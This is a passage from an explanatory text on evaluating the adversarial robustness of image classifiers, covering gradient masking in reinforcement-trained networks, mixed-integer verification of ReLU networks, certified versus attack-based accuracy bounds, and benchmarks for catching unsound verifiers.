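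*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows why both checks matter. The researchers trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed the right class. During training, the network guessed uniformly at random half of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

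| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial training | Reinforcement, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| PGD inputs made on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |
| PGD inputs made on the adversarially trained supervised network | 7.2 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 22.6 |

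The supervised network kept more accuracy under AutoAttack's components than under plain PGD, so the two evaluations probably used different bounds. It is safer to compare networks within a row than across rows.

Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy under PGD by 51 points, but by only 1.3 under Auto-PGD and 0.4 under Square Attack. Inputs made to evade the supervised network reduced the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%. Evading inputs therefore still existed, and PGD had failed to find them. Zou and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients, which during the attack were about a sixth as long as on the supervised network. Successive gradients also often pointed in opposing directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2 instead of 0.8. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes evading inputs harder to find without removing them.

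The combination with adversarial training has better support. Its accuracy was 11 points higher than the adversarially trained supervised network's under Auto-PGD and 13 points higher under Square Attack. But its accuracy was 48.6% under PGD and only 22.6% on inputs transferred from another network, which is the second sign of masking. Zou and colleagues did not try an attack designed for their networks, such as one that averages the loss over nearby points. Their baseline was also weak, since its adversarial training used single-step attacks with a bound of 3/255. Some of the lead may be genuine, but the experiments don't show how much.

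### Exact answers

For some networks, a program can settle whether an evading input exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) turns the question into linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain. Suppose the unit receives z, outputs y = max(z, 0), and z must lie between l and u for every allowed input. The constraints are

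y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The unit is always on if l is at least 0 and always off if u is at most 0, so neither case needs the variable a. A solver searches through combinations of values for the remaining variables, discarding groups that can't contain a solution. If it finishes, it either finds an evading input or proves that none exists.

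A certificate can take less computation if it only has to bound the score from below. Take g(x) = 0.1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.2) and an input at 0.5 with a distance bound of 0.2. The first unit's output lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining the worst cases gives a lower limit of 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is too low to certify the input. The score is actually 0.3 throughout this range, because the two outputs rise and fall together and their changes cancel. With a distance bound of 0.05, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.2 and certifies the input.

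The true robust accuracy must therefore lie between the share of inputs with a certificate and the share that survive an attack. The mixed-integer paper reports both limits and the exact answer for four versions of a small MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, each trained for a different ℓ∞ bound:

| Bound | Earlier certificates | Exact robust accuracy | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
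| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.27 points at a bound of 0.1 and by 9.76 points at 0.4. The network tested at 0.4 misclassified 26.13% of images without any attack, and another 22.85% had an evading input within that distance. PGD missed about 43% of this second group. These networks were trained to minimise a provable bound on the loss, so the gap may differ for other training methods. On a small adversarially trained network with a bound of 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.71 points.

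PGD with one random start usually succeeded when the smallest change that evades the classifier was small, but its success rate dropped sharply when that change was close to the distance bound. In that case, few starting points lead to an evading input. More restarts help but aren't always enough. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change the label of a handwritten "8" within a distance of 0.1, but an exact solver found an image within the same bound that the network classified as a "2".

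Bounds on a network's outputs can also guide an attack. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) reports an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD on three adversarially trained MNIST networks. The paper compares the attacks after 100,000 random starts each and concludes that PGD is not the strongest possible gradient attack, contrary to a conjecture by Mądry and colleagues.

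Exact methods remain limited by time, but the number of units is a poor guide to how long they take. On CIFAR-10, the mixed-integer solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images for a network with 107,496 units. On MNIST, it did so on 16.45% of images for a network with just 500. The number of ReLUs that can switch on or off within the bound matters more. Training had left most of the large network's units fixed, but the network classified only 27% of unmodified images correctly. For large networks, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) instead proposes searching directly over the regions in which a network is linear. This attack depends less on the gradient, but it cannot prove that no evading input exists.

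Verification software can have errors too. If a verifier reports that an input is robust and no attack succeeds, a false proof may go unnoticed. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides networks with planted evading inputs that strong attacks fail to find. Of its 26 networks, 22 contain at least seven such inputs, which tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version in which every problem has an evading input, and some of these inputs were deliberately made hard for PGD to find. A verifier that reports any of these problems as robust probably has a bug.
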